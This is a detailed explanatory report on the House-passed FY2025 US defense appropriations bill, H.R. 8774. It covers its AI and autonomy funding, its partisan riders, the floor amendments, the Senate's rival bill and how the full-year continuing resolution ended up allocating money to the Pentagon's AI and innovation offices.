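# The House-passed US defense appropriations bill for fiscal year 2025 and its provisions on AI and autonomy

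## How Congress funds the military, and what the House committee had to work with in early 2024

H.R. 8774, the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2025, was the House of Representatives' bill to pay for most of the US military in fiscal year 2025, which ran from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. The House passed it by 217 votes to 198 on 28 June 2024, but it never became law. Congress instead funded the department through two short continuing resolutions and a third for the full year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2025). A continuing resolution keeps the government running, usually near the previous year's funding levels.

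House Report 118-557, the committee report that accompanied the bill, runs to more than 300 pages and mixes funding tables with written instructions to the Pentagon. Most of the detail on military artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons and the offices that bring commercial technology into the armed forces is in that report, not in the bill. Only some of its pages would have had legal force.

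### From budget request to law

Congress handles military spending in two bills each year. The Armed Services Committees write the authorization bill, which sets policy and recommends funding levels. The appropriations bill provides the money, so Congress can authorize a program without funding it.

The two bills also differ in scope, which is why several "defense budget" figures circulate for the same year. President Biden asked for $895.2 billion for national defense as a whole, of which about $883.7 billion fell within the authorization act, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The Pentagon's share of the request was $849.8 billion. The defense appropriations act covers less, roughly $833 billion, because other bills pay for military construction, family housing and nuclear warheads.

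In the House, the Appropriations Committee's Subcommittee on Defense writes the bill. Ken Calvert, a California Republican, chaired the subcommittee in 2024, and the Office of Rep. Ken Calvert's *Appropriations Committee Approves FY25 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2024) credits him as the bill's author. Betty McCollum of Minnesota was the ranking member, or senior Democrat. Calvert referred to her as such when he presented the bill on the House floor, according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024).

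The cycle starts with the President's request, which reached Congress on 11 March 2024. The Congressional Research Service noted that it came late partly because Congress had not finished the fiscal 2024 appropriations. Agencies then send budget justifications, which explain the request in much more detail. Between March and June the subcommittee held five open hearings, ten classified sessions, and a day for other members to press their priorities. The full Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 13 June and reported it to the House, with its report, on 17 June.

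After the House passes a bill, the Senate normally acts on its own bill, negotiators agree on one text, both chambers pass it, and the President signs it. H.R. 8774 passed the House but went no further.

### Which parts of the package bind

The text of an appropriations act is law. It sets a total for each account, such as Air Force research, and adds general provisions, including bans on using the money for specified purposes. An account can hold tens of billions of dollars, so readers can learn very little about any one AI program from the text alone.

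That detail is in the project-level tables of the committee report, which split each account into programs and list every change the committee made to the request. Section 8006 of the bill would have given these tables the force of law. The provision matters most where Congress adds money. If the committee adds $10 million to a line for a named purpose, the department has to spend it on that purpose. In the joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee described Section 8006 of that year's act as governing increases in the tables and limiting the department's power to reprogram them. The two chambers negotiate the final tables together, so the House's version is an opening position.

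Report language, the text that accompanies the tables in a committee report, has no statutory force. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024) uses verbs that range from "directs", the strongest, through "expects" and "urges" to "encourages". The committee directed the Navy Secretary to report within 30 days of enactment on other uses for a class of ships that the Navy wanted to retire, but no court would enforce that deadline. Departments mostly comply anyway, because the same committee writes the next year's bill.

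The *congressional special interest item* falls between the two. The committee applied this label to any item it had increased or specifically cut in the tables, and to any sum in a paragraph that uses the words "only for" or "only to". The Pentagon must enter each such item, at the stated amount, on the form that serves as its baseline for later changes, and must follow separate approval procedures to move the money.

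### How far the Pentagon can move money afterwards

Because programs slip and prices change, the department has some freedom to reprogram money, or move it from one program to another within an account. For procurement and for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E, the budget title that holds most military AI work), the committee set the limit at $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less. The congressional defense committees must approve anything beyond that in advance.

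For a hypothetical research line of $40 million, the limit is $8 million, because 20 percent of the line is less than $15 million. The limit is cumulative, so if the department takes $5 million out of the line in December, it can take only another $3 million on its own authority. If it wants $4 million more in April, it has to ask. The 20 percent limit applies to every line below $75 million, the point at which 20 percent equals $15 million. Above that, the limit stays at $15 million, which is a smaller share of a larger line. On a line of $375 million, it is 4 percent.

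In its *Defense Budget Overview* (2024), the Department of Defense asked Congress to raise the thresholds to $25 million for research and $40 million for procurement, arguing that the limits should have grown with the budget since fiscal 2003. This would not have helped the hypothetical $40 million line if Congress had kept the 20 percent test. The House committee instead kept the smaller increases that Congress had enacted for fiscal 2024, and presented this as one of several responses to a commission on Pentagon budgeting that had delivered its final report in March.

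### The spending cap and the bill's total

Spending caps limited how much the committee could add to the Pentagon's request. In June 2023 Biden had signed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a deal that suspended the federal debt limit in exchange for caps on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. Spending above the caps would trigger sequestration, which means automatic across-the-board cuts. The deal allowed defense spending to grow by one percent in fiscal 2025.

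Nobody involved seems to have liked the total. The committee complained in its report that it "fails to keep pace with inflation". The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* quotes Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, calling it "the hand dealt to us". The Pentagon protected pay and readiness and trimmed programs that would not have reached the forces until the 2030s.

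The report contains a small puzzle about the bill's total. On its first page the committee gave $833.053 billion as the President's request. Two pages later the same figure is the committee's own recommendation, and exceeds the request by $151.879 million. Both cannot be true, and the second is right. Subtracting the difference gives a request of $832.901 billion, and the Congressional Research Service's funding table has $832.9 billion for the request against $833.1 billion for the House bill. The growth rate fits as well. The Congressional Research Service (2024) put the House bill $8.57 billion, or one percent, above the fiscal 2024 level, which was $824.5 billion. (A figure of $833.4 billion for the request also circulates. It includes about half a billion dollars of mandatory money, which does not count against the cap.)

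So the committee had about $152 million of net room in an $833 billion bill, or less than 0.02 percent. Any real increase required cuts elsewhere. The committee set RDT&E $2.9 billion above the request and military personnel $1.8 billion above it, and cut $2.1 billion from operation and maintenance and $1.4 billion from procurement.

### What the administration asked for AI

The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, according to March 2024 news coverage and the Department of Defense's *FY2025 Budget Request*, the comptroller's briefing slides. That was about 0.2 percent of the department's total request and no more than it had sought for AI the year before. DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024) reports that officials blamed the spending cap and denied any loss of interest. The slides list a further $1.4 billion for Combined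 Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and allies. That work also involves AI, and the slides do not show whether the two sums overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

It is hard to say what the $1.8 billion bought. The department said it covered workforce development and department-wide data management as well as AI and machine-learning tools. Officials could not immediately list the programs behind the total when DefenseScoop asked. Michael McCord, the Pentagon's comptroller, told reporters that AI spending was "a little hard to put your arms around" because it was in so many places, as C4ISRNET (2024) reported. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had counted more than 685 AI projects in the department.

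Deltek, a company that sells market research to government contractors, searches the budget for keywords. Its *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* puts the total for programs related to AI and machine learning at $20.9 billion, more than eleven times the official figure. A keyword search can include the whole cost of a program in which AI is a minor component. Counting only budget lines with "artificial intelligence" in the title undercounts instead. The Army had three such research lines, totaling $48.9 million, but this method would leave out its $92.5 million request for a tactical unmanned ground vehicle. These totals measure different things, so a claim that Congress raised or cut "AI spending" means little unless it specifies which programs are counted.

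Figures for individual budget lines are more reliable. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) runs the Pentagon's central AI office. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), based in Silicon Valley, brings commercial technology into military use. The table lists their main research lines from the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2024), the official list of research requests. The last column applies the House committee's reprogramming rule to the requested amounts.

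| Research line | Fiscal 2024 request ($ million) | Fiscal 2025 request ($ million) | Reprogramming limit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO demonstration and validation | 615.2 | 371.8 | 15.0 |
| Alpha-1 development | none | 53.3 | 10.7 |
| Joint command-and-control development and experimentation | none | 222.9 | 15.0 |
| CDAO activities | 17.2 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| DIU | 104.7 | 109.6 | 15.0 |

The department probably split the CDAO's largest line into three for fiscal 2025. That line fell 40 percent, but two new lines, Alpha-1 and command and control, also funded the office's work, and the four lines together come to $657 million, slightly more than the year before. The split would have given Congress a better view of the work and the CDAO less freedom to shift money within it. The list covers only research and leaves out whatever the two offices received for operations or procurement.

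Replicator had no budget line of its own. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced the initiative in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. She put its cost at around $500 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Hicks* (2024), and McCord said the 2025 money was already in the request. That money was spread across the services' programs, and Hicks chose not to disclose where for security reasons. Officials would discuss the details with the committees only in classified settings.

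A budget document published on 11 March described $67 million as moving from DIU to the services for Replicator, but the department then deleted the passage. Officials said someone had used the wrong baseline for DIU, $176.3 million instead of $95.2 million, and one blamed the error on a "very skeleton" DIU staff (DiNardo, 2024, *DOD corrects Replicator inaccuracy, providing rare glimpse into budget decision process*).

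### The 2024 act overtakes the request

On 23 March 2024, twelve days after the 2025 request came out, Biden signed the long-delayed appropriations act for fiscal 2024. According to DiNardo, it gave DIU $946 million, about nine times what the department had sought for its main DIU line that year. The act also raised the reprogramming thresholds, and the House committee later described its innovation measures as foundational.

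Congress also funded Replicator, which did not exist when the Pentagon drew up its 2024 budget, but accounts of the sum differ. DiNardo reported that the act provided $200 million, with another $300 million to come from a classified reprogramming request. Department of Defense officials said in *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024) that the act provided approximately $300 million. Both accounts give a total of about $500 million for the year.

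The Pentagon had written its 2025 request without knowing any of this. It asked for $109.6 million for DIU on the assumption that DIU was a small office that scouts for technology, but Congress had just funded a large office that also buys technology. A senior defense official conceded to DiNardo that the department might have to go back to the committees about 2025, since "'24 now is a good bit different". Calvert's subcommittee began its work with a DIU request about one-ninth of what Congress had just provided, and under a spending cap that left almost no room to add money.

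## The House vote, the partisan riders and the floor amendments

The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 25. The full House passed it by 217 to 198, with 212 Republicans and 5 Democrats in favor and 1 Republican and 197 Democrats against, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 28, 2024* (2024). The parties fought over riders, which are policy provisions attached to spending bills, and over the bill's treatment of climate programs and Ukraine, while AI and autonomous weapons had almost nothing to do with the split.

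### The riders and the arguments over them

Most riders begin "None of the funds" and then name something the department may not pay for. Some are hard to recognize from their wording. Section 8150 of *H.R. 8774*, as passed by the U.S. House of Representatives, does not mention abortion, but it would have barred the Pentagon from carrying out a memorandum of 20 October 2022. That memorandum was the basis for giving troops and their families leave and travel allowances for reproductive care.

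Betty McCollum, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, made the fullest case against blocking the Pentagon's abortion travel policy in the floor debate in the Congressional Record. The Pentagon may perform abortions only after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger. McCollum said eighteen states had total or six-week bans, and some lacked even those exceptions. She counted 80,000 servicewomen and 170,000 military spouses in those states. Service members do not choose their postings, so without the travel policy many would have had no practical access to care.

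Two sections dealt with gender-affirming care. Section 8153 would have ended funding for surgery and hormone therapy. Section 8144 applied to children in the Exceptional Family Member Program, which supports military families with special needs. The White House objected that this program provides no health care. But the program does coordinate postings, and the section would also have blocked transfers that gave a child access to such treatment.

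On diversity, sections 8155 and 8158 would have cut off funding for the department's strategic plan, three executive orders and every diversity, equity or inclusion office. Section 8113 would have barred funding for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, but McCollum pointed out that the Defense Department had never funded that agency.

The climate provisions mattered more in practice. Section 8160 would have blocked spending on all or part of seven executive orders, and the bill cut $621 million that the committee had identified as climate-related. The administration said the money was for protecting energy, water and other infrastructure at bases. McCollum cited Guam, where she put the cost of repairing typhoon damage to military installations at more than $50 billion.

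The bill also left out the Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative, a long-term military aid program that had been in the regular defense bill since 2016. But the House voted 335 to 76 against a proposal by Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia to ban Ukraine funding altogether.

Republicans defended the riders as a group, but none defended the individual bans in detail during the general debate. Ken Calvert, the bill's author, said the riders would steer the Pentagon "away from divisive partisan policies and toward military readiness". Jake Ellzey of Texas argued that enemies would notice if the country put social issues ahead of lethality. Ed Case, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that the majority's idea of readiness was too narrow and that the military disagreed with most of the cuts. He also said that "the foundation of a solid and responsible bill" lay underneath.

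### Disinformation, AI tools and the veto threat

One rider, Section 8147, could have affected AI. It would have barred the department from spending money to classify, or help classify, any communication by a "United States person" as misinformation, disinformation or malinformation, and from funding groups that press companies to remove lawful speech. Section 8159 would have barred funding by name for NewsGuard Technologies, which rates the reliability of news sites.

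Neither section mentions AI or software. But the ban in section 8147 covers what the department does with a message, whatever tool it uses, so it would presumably have applied to an AI system that labeled Americans' posts as well as to an analyst who did so by hand. A system for spotting foreign propaganda could also have violated the ban, because it cannot always tell a foreign account from an American one and the section makes no exception for errors. Democrats did not raise this point. McCollum cited Russia's false stories about Ukrainian-American biological weapons, which she said the rider would leave unanswered, and Rosa DeLauro, the full committee's senior Democrat, warned about foreign meddling in an election year.

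President Biden threatened a veto on 24 June, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2024). Its objections cover many individual riders and several funding decisions, including the lack of Ukraine funds, $761 million less than requested for shipbuilding, and a cut of more than $900 million to civilian personnel. None of the objections concerns AI, autonomous systems, Replicator or the Defense Innovation Unit. The closest is to sections that would have stopped the Pentagon from retiring older aircraft, which the administration wanted to do partly to pay for modernization. The office also objected in general terms to making executive actions depend on the appropriations committees' approval.

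The lack of objections on AI does not mean that the administration agreed with the House about it. But the administration even defended the fleet of executive jets that carries members of Congress, so it would probably have raised AI if it had been very concerned.

### How the House dealt with 193 amendments

Members submitted more than 400 amendments to the Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on. The committee allowed 193. It voted 9 to 4 against allowing each of the three amendments that Democrats pressed hardest, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8774* (2024). McCollum wanted to strike the abortion rider, Sara Jacobs of California wanted to strike the LGBTQ provisions, and Marcy Kaptur of Ohio wanted to restore $300 million for Ukraine. Some AI proposals also failed at this stage, including one to provide $10 million for AI-enabled flight management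 at Air Mobility Command. The House adopted the committee's terms on 26 June by 207 to 201.

The terms let the Appropriations chair bundle amendments into blocks, with 20 minutes of debate for each. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counted 179 program increases in these blocks, each paired with a cut. The House passed the blocks with virtually no debate and by voice vote, in which members call out aye or no without their names being recorded.

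The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 8774* (2024) lists the outcomes of all 193 amendments. Of these, 179 were grouped into five blocks, 3 passed individually by voice vote, 7 went to recorded votes and 4 were never offered. The watchdog's 179 "increases" are therefore all the amendments in the blocks, but the word is too strong for some of them. A few were requests for studies or reports, and many added a sum to an account and subtracted the same sum from it.

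The House does this because a floor amendment on money usually edits only the totals in the bill. Jerry Carl of Alabama, for example, wanted $10 million for an Army laser. His amendment inserted "(reduced by $10,000,000)" after the figure for defense-wide operations and "(increased by $10,000,000)" after the figure for Army research, without mentioning a laser. An amendment that raises and lowers the same figure leaves the total unchanged and only records the sponsor's wish. Even when an amendment did move money, negotiators would still have had to write the project into the final funding tables to make sure the department spent it as intended.

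Floor amendments most often took money from defense-wide operation and maintenance, which pays for agencies outside the military services. The edits in the passed bill add up to a net cut of about $552 million, or 1 percent of the account.

Some of the seven recorded votes also had less effect than they seemed to. The House voted 211 to 199 for an amendment by Claudia Tenney of New York banning a rule that would make contractors disclose greenhouse gas emissions, but Section 8149 of the bill already banned that rule. Tenney's other amendment, against an executive order on access to voting, passed 201 to 187. The House rejected a cut in the Defense Secretary's salary to $1, a ban on cluster munitions, and Pramila Jayapal's proposal to stop funding the "unfunded priorities" lists, in which commanders ask Congress for items outside the President's budget.

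### The amendments on AI, drones and autonomy

About 30 of the 193 amendments concerned AI, uncrewed vehicles or defenses against drones. All but one passed as part of the blocks. They funded or promoted particular projects, and none would have limited how the military uses AI or autonomous weapons. The sums and purposes in the table come from summaries that the House Rules Committee Democrats published. "Same account" means the sponsor took the money from the account that was to receive it, or only added and subtracted the same sum.

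| Lead sponsor | Purpose | $ million | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenney | Passive detection of drones | 15.0 | Defense-wide operations |
| Hinson | Marine Corps "intelligent gateway" to link platforms across the services | 12.5 | Defense-wide operations |
| Ezell | Autonomous surface and underwater vehicles | 10.0 | Defense-wide operations |
| Ezell | Autonomous systems for seabed warfare | 10.0 | Defense-wide operations |
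| Nunn | Wireless power for drones | 10.0 | Defense-wide operations |
| McCormick | Rugged AI computing for Army platforms | 7.7 | Defense-wide research |
| Keating | Navy sensing, uncrewed systems and autonomy | 5.0 | Defense-wide operations |
| Sorensen | 3D-printed skins for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters) | 5.0 | Defense-wide operations |
| Moore | Army unmanned ground vehicles | 4.9 | Defense-wide research |
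| McCormick | Autonomous resupply aircraft | 4.0 | Air Force research |
| Fallon | Tactical drones | 26.0 | Not stated |
| Dunn | Swarm oversight for autonomous airfields | 10.0 | Not stated |
| Strong | "Threat Counter Artificial Intelligence" | 5.0 | Not stated |
| Bergman | Small swarming systems for special operations | 5.0 | Not stated |
| Wilson | Four-legged ground robots, Army | 15.0 | Same account |
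| McGovern | Autonomous Vehicle Mobility Institute | 11.0 | Same account |
| Keating | Undersea autonomy research facilities | 10.0 | Same account |
| Hern | Human-machine teaming for soldiers | 10.0 | Same account |
| Mills | Icing prediction for Marine Corps MQ-9 drones | 10.0 | Same account |
| Amo | 3D-printed undersea vehicles | 8.0 | Same account |
| Cohen | Facility for drones in degraded environments | 8.0 | Same account |
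| Davis | Four-legged ground robots, special operations | 8.0 | Same account |
| Mills | Autonomy kits for existing vehicles | 6.0 | Same account |
| Wilson | Uncrewed logistics for the Marine Corps | 5.0 | Same account |
| Kiggans | Countering drones, Navy | 5.0 | Same account |
| Amo | Low-cost autonomous undersea vehicles | 3.0 | Same account |
| Williams | Air traffic integration for drones | 3.0 | Same account |
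| Kelly (Mississippi) | Autonomous detection in coastal waters | 2.5 | Same account |

Two more had no stated sum, one for robotic swarms to support lunar communications and one for tethered drones on Army robotic vehicles.

The amendments in the first ten rows, which clearly moved money from one account to another, total $84 million, or about 0.01 percent of the bill. Members of both parties sponsored amendments, several of them jointly. Zach Nunn of Iowa, unusually, explained his amendment during the general debate. He said wireless power would let American-made drones stay in the air longer, for uses from border security to combat.

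### The Moore amendment

Only one of these amendments went to a recorded vote. Barry Moore, with his fellow Alabama Republican Dale Strong, proposed to move $4.91 million from defense-wide research to Army research. According to the amendment's summary, the aim was to "defund DOD climate-change research" and pay for enhancements to unmanned ground vehicles.

The amendment passed by voice vote on 27 June. A member demanded a recorded vote, and it passed 210 to 201. The roll call in the Congressional Record shows one Democrat in favor, Henry Cuellar of Texas, and one Republican against, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

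The sum was small compared with the $92.5 million the Army had requested for a single tactical unmanned ground vehicle, about nineteen times as much. If the amendment followed the usual form, it changed two totals and named neither the climate projects nor the robots, so the research to be cut would be chosen later, by the department or in the final tables. The House had approved other amendments for ground robots that day without a recorded vote, including two for four-legged robots worth up to $15 million. Moore's amendment differed in taking its money from climate research, so the vote is better evidence of how the House divided on climate research than on autonomy.

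### Passage and the argument about delay

On 28 June Democrats tried to send the bill back to committee but lost on a party-line vote, 202 to 211. The House then passed the bill. Republican votes alone were enough to pass it, but it would have failed if ten Republicans had switched their votes.

McCollum's main argument about the process was that the riders would delay funding. She said the House had put similar provisions in its fiscal 2024 bill, which led to more than five months of continuing resolutions before negotiators rejected all the provisions in March. The White House also wrote that divisive provisions raised the threat of another continuing resolution.

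The record partly supports this. The delay was real, since fiscal 2024 was nearly six months old when Biden signed its defense appropriations into law. Calvert said that the new bill carried over multiple provisions from the House's 2024 version. Republicans were therefore again seeking provisions they had failed to get three months earlier, with the same President in office and Democrats still controlling the Senate.

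It is harder to show that riders caused the delay, because the parties were also fighting over how much to spend, and removing every rider from the defense bill would not have settled that dispute. In the same debate, DeLauro said Democrats would accept nothing less than a 1 percent increase for both defense and nondefense programs, and she accused the majority of breaking that deal across the twelve spending bills.

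No Republican speaker in the general debate directly answered the point about delay. Calvert argued that the provisions served readiness, but that does not explain how they would become law. The narrow Republican majority may better explain why they were included. If the riders won over wavering Republicans, they helped the House pass a bill, even one that would need rewriting later. Leaders could instead have dropped them and sought Democratic votes, and Case's remarks suggest that some were available.

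The Pentagon normally cannot start new programs under a continuing resolution, so the dispute over abortion travel could still delay work on AI and autonomy, including drone projects that neither party opposed.

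## The Senate's bill, the full-year continuing resolution and what became of the proposals

The Senate received H.R. 8774 on 8 July 2024, but its Appropriations Committee wrote its own bill, *S. 4921* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The committee approved it by 28 votes to 0 on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service, and issued Senate Report 118-204 with it. The House committee's vote had been much closer. Since senators of both parties supported S. 4921 unanimously, it probably did not include the House's bans on abortion travel, gender-affirming care and diversity programs.

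### How the Senate committee exceeded the House total

The Senate bill came to $852.2 billion, $18.6 billion more than the House's, entirely because of emergency funding. The spending cap did not apply to money that Congress and the President both designate as an emergency requirement. The House bill had no such money. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Defense Appropriations* (2024) explains that the Senate committee designated $20.8 billion as emergency funding. Without that money, the Senate bill was about $2.2 billion smaller than the House's.

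The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the 2025 update of the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Defense Appropriations*. The last column shows what Congress enacted. The Senate's figures for individual categories include emergency funding, but the enacted ones do not.

| | Request | House bill | Senate committee's bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 181.9 | 183.7 | 180.7 | 182.4 |
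| Operation and maintenance | 296.3 | 293.6 | 300.6 | 290.3 |
| Procurement | 166.8 | 165.4 | 175.2 | 167.5 |
| RDT&E | 143.2 | 146.5 | 145.1 | 141.2 |
| All regular discretionary money | 832.9 | 833.1 | 830.9 | 831.3 |
| Emergency money | none | none | 20.8 | 10.0 |
| Total, including mandatory money | 833.4 | 833.6 | 852.2 | 841.9 |

Research funding matters most for military AI, and the House was more generous there than the totals suggest. The Senate committee's $145.1 billion for research includes $3.4 billion of emergency money. Without it, the committee's figure is about $141.7 billion, $1.5 billion less than the Pentagon requested and $4.8 billion less than the House approved. The final law provided close to $141.7 billion.

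The label "emergency" fit some of the spending only loosely. The Senate Appropriations Committee included $1.2 billion for fuel shortfalls that it already anticipated and $3.4 billion to make 500 more Air Force aircraft available. It said many of the additions came from commanders' lists of unfunded requirements, the kind of list that Pramila Jayapal had tried to stop the House from funding. The largest item directly related to autonomous systems was $838.7 million to field more counter-drone equipment and field it sooner.

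### The Senate committee's doubts about rapid innovation

Both committees wanted new technology to reach troops faster. The House Appropriations Committee wrote of avoiding the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a military purchase, and of helping companies outside the traditional defense industry compete. The Senate committee was more skeptical that the Pentagon's innovation offices were achieving this. It recommended almost $2.2 billion for prototypes and early-stage or commercial technology, but complained that the money was managed by many offices with separate chains of command.

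Its main example was the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER), a program that tests the services' prototypes in joint field experiments. Fewer than a third of the RDER projects funded in fiscal 2023 had moved into the services, and the committee knew of no significant operational improvement from the program. The committee proposed slowing RDER's growth and shifting its money into a new Rapid Defense Innovation Reserve. The Pentagon could have used that money to continue RDER or to speed up the second group of Replicator systems, which it had not yet selected.

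The committee supported full funding for Replicator but said the department had apparently not fully worked out what training, personnel, facilities and military doctrine the systems would require. It wanted a proper test plan for each system and directed the head of DIU to consult the Pentagon's director of operational testing. The Deputy Defense Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have had to brief Congress on all of this within 60 days of enactment.

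This was closer oversight of autonomous weapons than anything in the House's floor amendments. The committee asked whether the systems would work and whether the services could use them, but proposed no limits on what the systems could do without human approval.

### Neither bill reaches the Senate floor

The Senate placed H.R. 8774 on its calendar on 12 September 2024, the last entry in the bill's history on FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker. The Senate debated neither that bill nor S. 4921. The Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025) reports that the House had passed five of the year's twelve appropriations bills before October and the Senate had considered none on the floor.

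Congress kept the government open with a continuing resolution on 26 September, which lasted until 20 December. A second, enacted on 21 December, ran until 14 March 2025. Both generally held Pentagon funding to fiscal 2024 levels, although the second added $5.7 billion for shipbuilding and $913 million for defense-wide operations in emergency funding. The Congressional Research Service noted that the restrictions included a ban on new starts and production increases. A program that needed 2025 money to begin therefore had to wait more than five months.

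In June, Betty McCollum had warned that the House's riders would lead to this kind of delay. The delay is weak evidence that she was right about the cause. The riders gave the Senate's Democratic majority a reason to reject the House bill, but they cannot explain why the Senate never brought its own unanimously approved bill, or any other spending bill that year, to the floor.

### The full-year law

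By March 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and they did not return to H.R. 8774. The House Appropriations Committee released the text of a full-year continuing resolution on 8 March, and the House passed it 217 to 213 three days later. In the Senate, 62 members voted to end debate, two more than necessary, and the bill passed 54 to 46 on 14 March. President Trump signed it the next day as Public Law 119-4. The Pentagon had not operated under a full-year continuing resolution since at least 1977, when the current fiscal calendar began.

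For the Pentagon, the U.S. Congress' *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2025) was closer to a short appropriations act than to a simple extension. It starts from the previous year's amounts and conditions but replaces most of the amounts for defense. Sections 1401 to 1408 set a new total for each account, including $46.8 billion for Air Force research and $35.2 billion for defense-wide research, the account that funds the CDAO and DIU.

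The full-year continuing resolution provided $141.2 billion for research, $7.1 billion less than in fiscal 2024 and $5.3 billion less than the House had approved in June. It also canceled $604 million of research money left over from 2024, most of it from the Air Force.

The Department of Defense's general transfer authority, which lets it shift money between accounts for unforeseen military needs, rose from $6 billion to $8 billion. The department's *FY 2025 Budget Execution Flexibilities Memo* explains that it may not transfer money to an item that Congress has refused to fund, and that it has agreed with the committees to seek their approval before a transfer, although the law requires only prompt notice to Congress. A separate $8 billion was available for operations under the US commands for the Middle East and Europe, but the law allowed transfers of that money only to personnel, operations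 and working-capital accounts, so none of it could go to AI research.

### How the failed bills still controlled new programs

Public Law 119-4 had no project-level tables. Without some substitute, the Pentagon could have divided $35.2 billion of defense-wide research largely as it liked.

Congress used the two failed bills instead. Section 1409 barred the department from starting or resuming any project unless H.R. 8774, as the House passed it, or S. 4921 had provided for it. Section 1422 gave the department 45 days to submit a detailed spending plan, which could include only programs that appeared in one of the bills or in the accompanying committee reports. The reports are important because few individual programs appear in the bills themselves.

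The House bill did have some legal effect, though not the effect the House intended. Appearing in H.R. 8774 or its report made a program eligible for money in 2025, but did not guarantee it the amount the House had chosen, or any money. Appearing in the Senate's documents also made a program eligible, so a program's survival does not show that the House was responsible for it.

The committees also regained some control over spending amounts. In the week after the law took effect, leaders of the defense subcommittees in both chambers reportedly sent the Pentagon tables of amounts for individual budget lines, which neither chamber had voted on. The department used the tables anyway and submitted its plan on 8 May, nine days after the deadline.

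The plan is the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2025), its annual baseline form for reprogramming. Notes in the 2025 edition mark the changes that came from the "post-enactment funding tables". Under a further note, the department may not reprogram money that Congress added for research or procurement, except where necessary to carry out the intended project properly. The department thus treated tables that were never enacted much as it would have treated those of a normal appropriations act.

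The arrangement seems to have needed some clarification. *House Report 119-162*, which accompanied the House Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2026 bill, includes a section on "Fiscal Year 2025 Enacted Positions". The committee's fiscal 2025 report had no section with that title.

### What the AI and innovation offices received

The Pentagon's plan shows the final sums for the CDAO, DIU and joint command and control. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

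| Research line | Requested | Final plan | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO demonstration and validation | 371.8 | 383.0 | Small additions and a transfer, less one cut |
| Alpha-1 development | 53.3 | 53.3 | No change |
| Joint command-and-control development and experimentation | 222.9 | 301.3 | Joint Fires Network moved from another line |
| CDAO activities | 9.3 | 9.3 | Addition of 12.0 moved to the first line |
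| DIU | 109.6 | 138.7 | Additions and transfers |
| DIU prototyping | none | 32.7 | Mostly transfers from two smaller programs |
| DIU fielding | none | 595.0 | Almost entirely additions |

The first four lines grew by 14 percent, from $657 million to $747 million, but $79 million of the increase is for the Joint Fires Network, a project to share targeting data between forces. The department had already requested that money under a different heading. Without it, the four lines grew by about $10 million, or less than 2 percent.

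Congress added $18 million to the CDAO's own lines: $3 million to prepare military data for large language models, $3 million to make data available to troops' AI systems, and $12 million for a pilot program on generating secure documents. The $12 million first went into the CDAO activities line, and the department then moved it to the office's main line for "proper execution". Congress also cut $6.9 million because the office had been slow to spend earlier money.

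DIU's three lines, by contrast, come to $766 million, seven times the $109.6 million the Pentagon requested. Most of this is in the fielding line, which was not in the request. That line includes $240 million for projects that a military service has committed to include in its own future budgets, and $220 million to support the combatant commands, which run military operations around the world. The $240 million is a direct response to the "valley of death", since it favors technology that already has a likely buyer.

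If the $946 million that DIU received for fiscal 2024 covers the same activities, the 2025 sum was about a fifth lower. It was still far closer to the 2024 amount than to the Pentagon's request. The plan also moved $34 million into DIU from two smaller programs, National Security Innovation Capital and the National Security Innovation Network. The network kept only $1.6 million of the $21.3 million requested for it.

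DIU received a much larger budget than it had requested but could not shift most of it to other work, because about $584 million of the $766 million carried the note restricting reprogramming.

Public Law 119-4 does not mention Replicator or the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, so the results for both are harder to determine from the law. CCA research had to come out of the $46.8 billion for the Air Force, and Replicator's money was spread among the services as before. The Senate's proposed Rapid Defense Innovation Reserve, which might have paid for more Replicator systems, does not appear in the plan's defense-wide research lines. Those lines include $23.8 million for RDER instead of the $53.1 million requested. The Senate committee's criticism of RDER may have contributed to the cut, but the only reason given in the plan is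 "program decrease".

### What happened to the amendments, riders and briefings

The House floor amendments are difficult to trace because the plan does not name sponsors. Two of them were for special operations forces, one providing $5 million for small swarming systems and the other $8 million for four-legged robots. Neither appears by name in Special Operations Command's research or procurement lines, though those lines include other additions for autonomy, among them $15 million for small autonomous boats and $10.2 million for loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking a target. Another amendment would have provided $3 million for integrating drones into air traffic, and the plan includes $7 million for managing drone traffic. The two could be related, but the sums differ and nothing in the plan connects them.

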